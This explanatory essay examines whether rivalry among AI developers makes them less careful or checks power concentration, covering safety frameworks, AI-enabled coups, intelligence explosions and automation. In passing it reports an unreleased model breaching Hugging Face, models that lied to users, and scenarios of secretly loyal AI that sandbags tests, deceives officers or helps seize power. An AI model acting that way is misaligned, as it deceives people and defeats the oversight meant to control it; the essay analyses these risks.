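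When research was public, the companies in the game almost always raced. They spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but often neglected it themselves until the end. The game's final technology is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy it the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever waited, although many players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Some teams paused at an earlier stage, and those games often ended better.

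The game's design explains some of this. Its creators built it so that companies would race ahead unless governments took early action, and they gave teams formal conditions for victory. Teams often reached the final technology on the last turn, when they had little to gain in the game by waiting. Most of the evidence comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who helped create the game, ruled on what happened in it and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases. The sessions are probably better evidence of how well-informed people expect AI companies to behave than of how the companies do behave.

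### Promises that depend on rivals

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another leading developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It sets four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

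Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause at the time. If every developer had the same clause and otherwise kept its promises, nobody would trigger it, because each could lower its safeguards only after another had. But a single careless developer could allow all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its level. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because if a terrorist can already get help from one unguarded model, a second may add little to the danger.

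In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the old version on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that a new model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

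Anthropic has gone further in making its promises depend on others. Its first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. A rewrite in February 2026 removed that commitment. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It does commit to staying in line with the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are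 doing so. Its promises therefore become stricter if its rivals are careful, unlike OpenAI's, which may loosen if one rival is careless.

Google DeepMind similarly warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's critics see the rewrite as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company had abandoned a commitment not to move ahead when that would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, replied that earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, which is much weaker than a commitment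 to pause.

Anthropic admits in its policy that the situation it describes, in which careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". The company loosened its promise because of what rivals might do, much as a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model may race only because it expects the other firm to. The looser promise removes one obstacle to taking less care, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic now does so in practice.

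At least one company has also slowed down in the middle of a race. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI described a pause in training and testing as a competitive disadvantage. If so, the company knew it might fall behind and paused anyway, though only after one of its models had broken into another company.

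### Racing to the top

Competition could also raise safety standards. In a "race to the top", one company adopts a precaution, and the others follow because they don't want to look worse to customers, employees or governments. After Anthropic published the first safety framework, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, by GovAI's count. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Companies also publish safety methods that their competitors can use. For example, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from OpenAI, sets out early guidelines for the safety documentation the company thinks developers should have to produce before continuing a major training run.

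It is hard to tell how much of this is copying, because governments were pushing in the same direction. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a further document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices matched legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework also traces part of its approach to a proposal by the evaluator METR. Two companies' policies may therefore look alike because both drew on METR, even if neither copied the other.

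The timing slightly supports the idea of a race to the top. Companies adopted the earliest safety frameworks before laws required them, and GovAI reports that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The companies' voluntary policies may therefore have shaped the rules that now bind their competitors, but this kind of race to the top also required legislation.

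A better test would look at precautions that no law requires. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If rivals adopted such practices soon after one another, without any government asking, copying would be the more likely explanation. The test should also count cases where companies follow each other in weakening their precautions. Anthropic made its promises more conditional ten months after OpenAI announced its competitor clause, although the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

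### Rivalry or some other pressure?

The best evidence that rivalry reduces care comes from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written that they may weaken their safety commitments or requirements because of what other developers do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Companies know their own reasons better than outsiders do, but competition is a more respectable excuse than profit, and a company could use it to justify cuts it wanted to make anyway.

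Some pressures would remain even without rivals. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, and a monopolist would have the same difficulty. A monopolist's investors would also want their money back soon. In Gan's model, this impatience matters much less than the contest for the prize, but that result follows from numbers Gan chose, which nobody has measured in real companies.

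Developers therefore probably respond to one another's carelessness, as both the volunteers' choices and the companies' policies suggest. The size of the effect is unknown, and there is even less evidence on whether a fourth laboratory or a shorter lead would make developers more careless. Repeating the two-player experiment with some people racing alone would be a cheap way to begin separating the effect of rivalry from the appeal of faster progress. Anthropic's conditional commitments could eventually provide a test with real stakes. If its rivals adopt the industry-wide recommendations and Anthropic still does not follow them, something other than competition was holding it back.

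## How can rivals keep a leader from dominating?

A close rival may make a developer less careful, but it may also be able to stop that developer from taking power, depending on how the developer tries to do it. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

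More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions were sometimes enough if the rest of the army stood aside, but the plotters still had to find soldiers willing to follow them. AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could insist that robot soldiers obey one person's orders, even illegal ones. A chief executive could tell the company's research AIs to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and each generation could pass on that loyalty until an army bought a loyal system. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to hack the army's robots or secretly build its own weapons.

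Rival developers probably restrain one another better than they restrain a head of state. A company can refuse to supply AI soldiers that put the president's orders above the law, but the more suppliers there are, the more likely the president is to find one that will supply them.

### Resisting a rival

A developer that wants to dominate has to overpower its rivals and everyone who uses the rivals' AI. Suppose Ash, one of the three companies in the invented industry, plans to hack the army's computers. If Birch's models are about as good as Ash's, the army can use them to find and fix the flaws in its computers before Ash exploits them.

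A rival can keep a leader from dominating only if it is close behind and wants to resist, and if defence is not much harder than attack. Somebody must also notice the leader's plan in time. Companies have no soldiers of their own, so whoever commands the soldiers must already have access to the rival's models. Cotton-Barratt warns in *AI centralization and the One Ring* that a few developers could collude, in which case having three might be little better than having one.

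An army may also have fewer independent suppliers than it thinks. In a scenario from Forethought, officers can choose among several AI advisers, but most use the same one because it is the most capable. Plotters hack it and make it tell all these officers at once that a coup has wide support and has almost succeeded. Similarly, an army that buys robots from five manufacturers depends on a single developer if all five used that developer's AI to design them, because every robot could have the same hidden loyalty or security flaw. Buyers therefore have to keep using the second-best developer's AI, even when the best developer's would suit them better in the short run.

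### Exposing hidden loyalties

Finding a secret loyalty in an AI model takes expertise that few people outside the leading developers have. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, though in April 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover. Better AI would help some people hide loyalties and others look for them. The danger comes when one developer is far ahead, because only its own staff and AI would then understand the latest methods, and the AI that carried out an audit might share the loyalty it was looking for. A rival at the same level knows the same methods and could win customers by exposing a fault. An army could also have one developer's models monitor another's.

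A rival's expertise is of limited use without access to the leader's models. Forethought wants auditors to see a model's internal workings, its training data, and ideally the code and records of how the developer made it. Companies have strong commercial reasons not to show these to a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but a loyalty could start in a research model that no outsider tests. Rivals therefore cannot replace independent auditors and whistleblowers, although they can train people who understand what the auditors find.

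Rivalry can also help someone who is trying to seize power. In an earlier note on whether to merge the Western AGI projects, Davidson and Hadshar point out that fierce competition gives a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would catch a secret loyalty in an AI system.

### Customers, staff and governments

Developers that compete for customers have reason to sell better AI sooner, to more people and at a lower price. The rest of society can then use strong AI to bargain, investigate and defend itself. A sole developer could keep its best systems to itself without losing customers to a rival.

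Competition can spread only the AI that developers are willing to sell. Forethought expects them to withhold the most dangerous abilities, such as military research and advanced hacking, and to release others after a delay that will matter more once AI speeds up AI research. The abilities that would help most in a coup are therefore the least likely to reach the public. Forethought suggests that developers share these with several trusted bodies, such as auditors, government safety institutes and representatives of every major party, to make a coup harder without arming terrorists.

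In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects that centralising access for safety lets a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier. Konwinski would prefer a research commons with enough resources to compete with those companies.

Customers also have to care whether a model is trustworthy. A reader who debated with Davidson and Hadshar online said that when several companies released models that lied blatantly, many people, including the reader, used them anyway because they were more capable. Customers may punish a weak model more than a dishonest one, and they can't punish a loyalty they don't know about.

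Staff have some power over a company if it needs them and a rival would hire them, because the company loses part of its lead when its best researchers leave. They lose this power as AI takes over their work. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* argues that a firm may become easier to seize as it automates, because whoever takes it over no longer needs its employees' cooperation.

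A government can also switch suppliers if it has kept more than one. It might try to absorb the developers, which is harder when there are several. Davidson and Hadshar argue that because there is only one American president, with limited attention, fewer projects would mean closer ties between each project and the government. A sole project would gain access to the state's other resources, and the two would become less independent of each other. Another reader doubted that having several companies offers much protection, because a government could control them without merging them, by using emergency powers, passing new laws, or just sending an agent to ask what was going on.

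### Power and temptation

Rough equality among developers might also keep people from wanting to seize power. Cotton-Barratt compares a single AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts those who use it. Most people have both selfish and generous aims, and others reward the generous ones. Hiding selfish aims takes effort, so people partly absorb the values that others reward. Someone too powerful to punish escapes this influence and may also hear less criticism. Developers of similar strength would still have a reason to behave well because they need one another's cooperation.

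One reader objected that OpenAI was already acting inconsistently with its charter, and that no other centre of power had reined it in. The race experiment described earlier suggests that rivals of similar strength may copy recklessness as readily as restraint, since players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. Cotton-Barratt called the essay deliberately one-sided, and later preferred to direct readers to more substantive research.

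### One Western project or several?

Davidson and Hadshar consider what would happen if the Western AGI projects merged, or if all but the leading one shut down. By "Western" they mostly mean American, because they assume AGI will arrive too soon for developers outside the United States and China to build it first. The table summarises the effects they describe in their note, which Forethought published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025.

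| | Likely effect of having one project | What could weaken or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Less | Teams inside the project might race; regulation might have restrained separate companies anyway |
| Racing with China | Could go either way | Pooled computing power could lengthen the American lead; bureaucracy or a faster Chinese programme could shorten it |
| Theft of models | Harder, but more tempting | The government could help several companies protect theirs |
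| Concentration of power | More | Good safeguards could keep the increase small |

A longer American lead might not bring more caution. If the government had merged the country's AI projects to beat China, slowing down might be politically difficult even when the United States was well ahead. China might also try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan.

A government could try to limit a single project's power by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar think such rules would be less reliable than real rivals, because a company with competitors must sell good models to survive, while a project that sells them because of a rule can stop when the rule changes. They have not seen a plan that comes close to explaining what would make the project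 obey its safeguards once it had enormous power.

Their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that merging American AI companies would be good. Their best guess is that it would be bad, partly because they think it would do little for safety. They expect China to speed up in response, and they think regulation could restrain American companies without a merger. They accept they could be wrong if separate companies proved impossible to secure or regulate, or if China could not keep up.

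Merging American companies into a single project could even spread power, if the separate companies would otherwise get far enough ahead for the United States to dominate the world. The merged project might be so slow and bureaucratic that China stays strong enough to resist. Davidson and Hadshar give this little weight because it depends on so many conditions.

According to the note, there is room for two developers if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build. In that case, rising costs would not force the merger that some people expect. For example, if AGI cost each developer $100 billion to build and customers would pay $250 billion in total, two developers that split the market equally would each make a profit of $25 billion. A leader might still pull away from the rest once AI did most of its research. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a government could prevent this by making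 the leader sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective computing power used for its best one. Effective computing power also counts improvements in algorithms.

Davidson and Hadshar think how well AI development is organized matters more than whether there is one project or several. One compromise would be a central project that only trains and safety-tests the basic models and must let private companies adapt and sell them. Another would keep several developers but require them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

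### More chances to fail, or to succeed

A reader of the note objected that more projects mean more chances of a misaligned AI. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of building one. If the chances are independent and a single misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six.

This calculation assumes that attack is easier than defence. The reader thought that an AI trying to destroy humanity would defeat an equally powerful one trying to protect it, because people die easily and give in to threats. Building an aligned AI three months before a misaligned one would then help little. But if an aligned AI could contain a misaligned one, a catastrophe would require all three projects to fail, a 1 in 8,000 chance. Developers that use similar methods may also fail together, which would bring both figures closer to the 5% risk of a single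 project.

Davidson and Hadshar replied that one good project might save the rest by discovering how to align AI and sharing the method, by showing experimentally that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, or by developing safe practices that are also profitable. The reader answered that companies are reluctant to give competitors valuable discoveries, and that they had not competed to be the safest in the previous year. The reader estimated the chance that each achievement, if it happened, would meaningfully change the risk at 75% for the alignment method, 30% for the experimental evidence and 20% for the profitable safe practices.

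The note's defender replied that, at current levels of capability and for a few more years, one responsible project does more good than one careless project does harm. This could reverse once AI can design weapons able to end the world. Later in the exchange, after companies had released the models that lied, the defender was more worried about racing but still thought that two projects were probably better than one, and probably also better than six. Someone can therefore value rivalry as a check on power without wanting as many developers as possible.

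Another reader thought the note had missed the most important consideration, that merging would greatly slow AI progress. Davidson and Hadshar had mentioned this mainly as a threat to the American lead over China. They agreed it was reasonable to see the extra time for safety as a large benefit, but did not favour gaining it through bureaucracy that also made the project less competent.

Readers disagreed about whether centralisation slowed nuclear fusion research. One said that progress slowed to a crawl after the field was centralised, while another replied that the necessary magnets and electronics did not yet exist. The centralised Manhattan Project sped up work on the atomic bomb, but almost no Western group had been working on one before. AI is more like fusion because several well-funded developers already exist, but it is unclear how much centralisation slowed fusion.

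### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

OpenAI began as an attempt to create a rival to Google, which owned the AI laboratory DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through a lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. OpenAI launched as a non-profit in December 2015.

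In March 2016 a fact-checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI thought spreading advanced AI widely was the best protection against its misuse. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, replied that many agents of similar ability "could keep any one bad actor in check", but added that OpenAI didn't claim to have all the answers.

An outsider had warned OpenAI's founders that publishing their work might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, agreed that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness could help someone unscrupulous. He wrote that OpenAI would therefore share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, though everyone should still benefit from the results.

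OpenAI's founders were competing with DeepMind from the start. Altman heard that DeepMind planned large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 the day after its launch. Two months later, Musk told colleagues to give the company "a high sense of urgency" and wrote that DeepMind was causing "extreme mental stress".

OpenAI also had to grow to act as a counterweight. In *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars' worth of computing power. In July Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. The founders discussed creating a for-profit company, and then had to decide who would control it.

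In 2017, OpenAI's founders faced within their own organization the danger they had hoped to prevent at Google, that one person could control AGI. Musk wanted initial control of OpenAI and said it would shrink quickly as the board grew. In September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it was therefore "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". They also questioned why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive. Musk ended the talks the same day and left the board in February 2018.

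In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". In the same email he proposed a massive data centre and a staff of about 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company, Tesla, warned that if OpenAI kept publishing without enough money to compete, it might only be helping Google. Musk thought the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small, even with Tesla's help.

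OpenAI did become a rival to Google. As of April 2025, according to Forethought, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so without OpenAI, Google DeepMind might have been the only company to lead. But other companies had the money and motive to build advanced AI, and one of them might have caught up with Google instead. If so, OpenAI deserves less credit for preventing a monopoly and less blame for the AI race.

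The emails are good evidence that fear of a rival made OpenAI hurry, but we can't tell from them how much sooner AGI will arrive because of it, or how much safety work anyone skipped. By OpenAI's account, Musk founded another competitor, xAI, in 2023. If people who distrust the leading developers keep founding new ones, each attempt to check power adds another company to the race. The first competitor may do the most to end a monopoly, while later ones may add less protection against concentrated power and increase the pressure to hurry.

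OpenAI's history also suggests that competing with a company is easier than making it keep its promises. Musk sued OpenAI for $150 billion over its move away from its original structure, and a jury rejected the claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

### How close the leaders are now

According to Cotra, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been a few months apart for the last couple of years. That may be close enough for them to check one another, but outsiders cannot easily measure the gap.

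Companies with equally good models may still have unequal power, since one with ten times the computing power can run about ten times as many copies.

Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. Forethought noted in 2025 that developers were already using new models internally months before releasing them. That delay could grow if worries about safety and security increase. Suppose Ash and Birch release equally good models on the same day, but Ash finished its model two months ago and Birch six months ago. They would rank equally, although Birch may be four months ahead.

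A small group might also hide its progress. Forethought warns that people who controlled a secretly loyal model could tell it to do badly on tests, and notes that in April 2025 no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do. A company could therefore appear to have lost its lead while still being months ahead, without its rivals or the government knowing.

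## When does a race concentrate power instead?

A hidden lead of a few months may do little harm while AI improves at a steady pace. If progress speeds up sharply, the same lead could become impossible for rivals to close, and the race would end in the monopoly that competition was supposed to prevent. A race that nobody wins can also concentrate power. It may become too expensive for all but a few companies, give a government reason to take control of them, or produce AI that makes most people's work unnecessary.

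### How three months could become a decisive advantage

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects the first actor with superintelligence to dominate the world. In this view, once AI does all the research, each developer's speed depends only on how good its own AI is at research. Even the smallest lead would then grow at an ever faster rate until it became a decisive advantage, large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals together.

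Whether this follows depends on what happens after the initial speedup. Suppose Ash is three months ahead of Birch when Ash's AI becomes good enough to take over its research, which makes that research ten times faster. Birch gets the same speedup when it reaches that level three months later. The table measures progress in months of work at the old speed and assumes that each company's gains run out after four months at the faster speed.

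| Months since Ash sped up | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's progress | 3 | 13 | 23 | 33 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Birch's progress | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 23 | 33 | 43 |
| Gap | 3 | 12 | 21 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Birch reaches each level of capability three months after Ash. The gap in capability grows tenfold while only Ash is progressing quickly, stops growing once Birch speeds up too, and closes when Ash can make no further gains. But for about three months, Ash's AI is ahead by at least 20 months of progress at the earlier, slower pace, and Ash might use that time to make sure Birch never catches up.

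The gap keeps growing only if the acceleration continues. If Ash's research ran at 100 times its starting speed from the third month, and Birch again followed three months later, the gap would be 300 months, or 25 years, by the sixth month. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise predicts that AI that improves itself will widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything.

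In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought considers what a leader could do with such a gap. If developers can align AGI, someone has to decide what to align it to. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would then control the AGI and every later system it builds. After a large enough intelligence explosion, those systems might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and sabotage competing projects. The project would give power back only if it chose to. Forethought calls these abilities speculative and argues only that the possibility deserves serious attention.

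The project's power would depend on how fast AI improved, how long the rapid improvement lasted, and how much of it the project could achieve without outsiders. Software matters most for the third. Developers can use an improved AI for further research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require new factories that take years to build. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that advances in software alone could be enough to sustain rapid improvement. If they weren't, Ash would need chipmakers and builders to keep its lead, and they could sell to Birch as well.

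Forethought thinks a private company is the kind of project least likely to end up governing the world. The company's government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over once its power becomes obvious. A government that led the project would have no authority above it. Other countries could still threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, unless that government shared its models.

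### Copying, theft and physical limits

The calculation for Ash and Birch assumes that Birch learns nothing from Ash. Whitfill, in a short forum post, doubts that an intelligence explosion would lock in a lead, because a follower could use the leader's product. If OpenAI used GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8, a rival could use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having paid for the earlier steps. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to stop GPT-8 from helping competitors or keep it for internal use. OpenAI would lose sales by keeping it internal, but a leader has more reason to accept that loss as AI becomes more valuable for research.

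A rival might also steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that companies' current security cannot stop well-resourced states from doing this, so a huge lead may be hard to keep. A theft in the third month would eliminate Birch's 30-month gap. Birch would still need the skill to improve the stolen model, and enough chips to run as many copies of it as Ash does. Theft is therefore better at closing the gap between the United States and China than the gap between a large company and a small one.

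A leader would also have to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI gives a state a decisive military advantage only if it suddenly undermines other states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the leader pulled ahead gradually, its rivals would see the result coming and could spy on the project or attack it, and its advances would probably spread to other countries in the meantime.

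So far followers have kept up well. In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that China and Japan, with much cheaper models, had come closer to the American leaders faster than intelligence agencies expected. This is good evidence that followers can catch up without spending much while humans still set much of the pace of research. It is weaker evidence about a period when research moves so fast that three months bring as much progress as thirty do now.

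A leader could also pull away without an intelligence explosion. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models a bloc of countries that deploys better AI, earns more from it, and reinvests the earnings in improving its AI further. Rivals may erode the lead by investing and imitating, but if the feedback is strong enough, they can no longer catch up through policy or market competition. According to an essay about the model, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, its limitations include having only two blocs, leaving out alliances, and tracking income instead of military power.

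A country would take a long time to dominate the world through economic growth alone. Rose Hadshar considers this route in her 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration. The country would need more than half of the world's output to begin with, and no country now has more than about a quarter. It would also have to give up some gains from trade and keep its technology from spreading.

### When only a few can afford to compete

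In August 2026 Amodei argued publicly with the investor Gavin Baker, after claims that people at Anthropic expected a single company to dominate the future. Amodei wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power" and, according to Fortune (2026), attributed this to scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as its developer spends more resources building it. If more spending reliably buys better AI, the richest developers can stay ahead by outspending the rest. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Grok-4, the most expensive model as of 2025, cost $480 million to train.

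According to Fortune (2026), Amodei also said that concentrated economic power was very different from a future with only one or a few companies. The distinction is reasonable, since three firms can hold most of the power in an industry of twenty. Amodei thinks open weights spread power less than they might seem to, because although anyone can download a model, those with the most chips can run the most copies.

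Critics of regulation often say it worsens concentration by burdening small firms. Amodei replies that good rules can do the opposite, citing California's AI safety law SB 53, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic supported that law and also benefits from the economies of scale Amodei describes. His admission that AI concentrates power is therefore more credible than his assurance that Anthropic's preferred rules would limit it.

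The suppliers have even fewer competitors. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Ash, Birch and Cedar might compete fiercely for customers while renting their computers from the same company, which could decide which of them grows.

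These suppliers could restrain a developer that tried to seize power by refusing to sell it chips or computing time. But a government that wanted to control AI would also need to pressure only a few companies. Export controls can also both check power and concentrate it. Anthropic credits them with helping democracies keep a substantial lead in computing power, and wants democracies to protect that lead. A larger American lead makes China less able to dominate other countries, but also less able to stop the United States from doing so.

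An oligopoly of developers still offers some protection against a single company that wants to rule, but its members have much less reason to protect the public from a danger they all profit from.

### A foreign rival and power at home

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence often argue that China would otherwise build it first and use it to defeat liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would let its owner dominate other states. They point out that the few people who controlled it would then have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States too. Those people might be the leaders of one company, the head of a government project, or part of the national security establishment, and democracy would depend on their goodwill.

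A race would make concentration of power harder to prevent. Katzke and Futerman compare superintelligence to a soldier who must refuse illegal orders, so somebody has to work out which principles override its operators' instructions. That takes time and public argument, but a state in a race would build the system quickly and in secret.

Their case depends on superintelligence giving a decisive military advantage, and they do not argue that it would. If the advantage were smaller, the United States might be unable to dominate China, but its government could still become much more powerful at home. A government already commands the army and police, so it needs less of an advantage over its own citizens than over a nuclear power. China's AI might deter an American attack on China, but it would not help an American judge whose rulings the president ignored.

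Hadshar's profile includes an invented scenario in which fear of a foreign rival concentrates power without a coup. An American company called Apex automates AI research in 2029, and competitors in China and elsewhere follow within months. Fearing that China will overtake the United States, the government ends domestic competition by putting all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president later tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI, the council's models predict that China will overtake the United States, and the attempt fails.

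Competition among American companies might also strengthen the government. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a forum post about Amodei's exchange with Baker, argues that a company far ahead of its competitors has great bargaining power over the government because the government cannot do without it. The post suggests that if OpenAI and Anthropic stay level, any dominant group would more likely consist of parts of the government and a few key developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* finds no predictable balance between AI companies and the state, citing the falling-out between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026.

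### What external threats have done to democracies

Political scientists have studied how foreign threats affect domestic power, mostly in disputes over land. In *Territorial threats and domestic institutions*, Gibler (2012) explains how these threats can strengthen a leader. People who fear invasion look to the state for security and become less tolerant of dissent, so the opposition finds it hard to criticise the leader. Meanwhile, the leader commands a growing army, which can also suppress opponents. If the threat lasts, the leader can turn this temporary advantage into permanent executive powers.

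Karreth, Tir and Gibler (2022) tested part of this in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, using every democracy with a land neighbour between 1946 and 2016. They estimated how much danger each country's neighbours posed to its territory, whether or not a war had broken out, and controlled for other common causes of democratic failure. Democracies facing high threat failed more often. In *The Territorial Peace*, Gibler names India as one exception, since it has remained democratic through decades of conflict with Pakistan over Kashmir.

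We can't assume that an AI race would have an effect of this size, because Gibler's explanation relies on ordinary people's fear of occupation and on the large armies that states build to hold land. The United States and China share no border, and few Americans expect advances in Chinese AI to lead to a Chinese occupation. An AI race would probably have similar political effects only if people saw it as a threat to their homeland, although automated armies could give leaders the means of repression without mass recruitment.

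A subtler kind of centralisation may be a closer match for AI. *External Threat and Democratic Institutions* examined 49 democracies from 1989 to 2004 and found that those under high external threat were significantly less likely to let parliament veto military missions. Democratic competition in general did not necessarily suffer. With AI, elections could similarly stay free while the legislature no longer knew what the government's most powerful systems were doing. That would be easy to overlook, and it might matter more than it did in the 1990s, because the systems outside parliament's control could eventually do most of the state's work.

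### Competitors that leave everyone else powerless

Even if no company, government or country gets ahead, the owners of AI could together gain power over everyone else. Hadshar explains this by pointing out that powerful people have always needed many others to work for them. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders have to pay these workers and persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. If AI could do the work, leaders would no longer need the workers' labour or consent.

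Around half of the world's income, roughly $50 trillion a year, now pays for human labour. As AI replaces workers, more of that money would go to whoever owns the AI and the computers it runs on. Competition between Ash, Birch and Cedar would lower the price of AI, which would help customers but also make it cheaper to replace workers. An employer that kept its staff out of loyalty could lose business to one that replaced them.

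Governments would have less reason to care about their citizens too. At present, healthy and contented people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, so even a selfish government gains by looking after them. Suppose a government collects 70% of its revenue from workers and 10% from AI companies, and automation reverses those shares. If three companies of equal size pay the 70%, each provides about 23% of the revenue, and the government can risk annoying any one of them more easily than it could a monopolist. But it still depends more on the three companies than on its voters, who could no longer put pressure on it by going on strike because nobody would need their labour.

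AI companies could concentrate power without conspiring, just by each selling a useful product. Having thirty developers instead of three would spread the profits among more owners, but most people would still have lost the bargaining power that came from their work.

There are good reasons to doubt the extreme version. Hadshar notes that tasks only humans can do might become more valuable, at least for a time, and that strong competition could give ordinary people smarter AI and narrow the differences between them. Voters, journalists and civil society would also fight to keep their power while they still had it. The timing is very uncertain. In one survey, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automated by 2116.

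Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only when a small group gains power through AI, uses it to severely disempower most people, and makes the result impossible to contest or reverse. A few rich AI companies would not meet that standard on their own, because citizens could still tax them, break them up or vote for different rules, as long as they did so before losing the power to enforce those measures.

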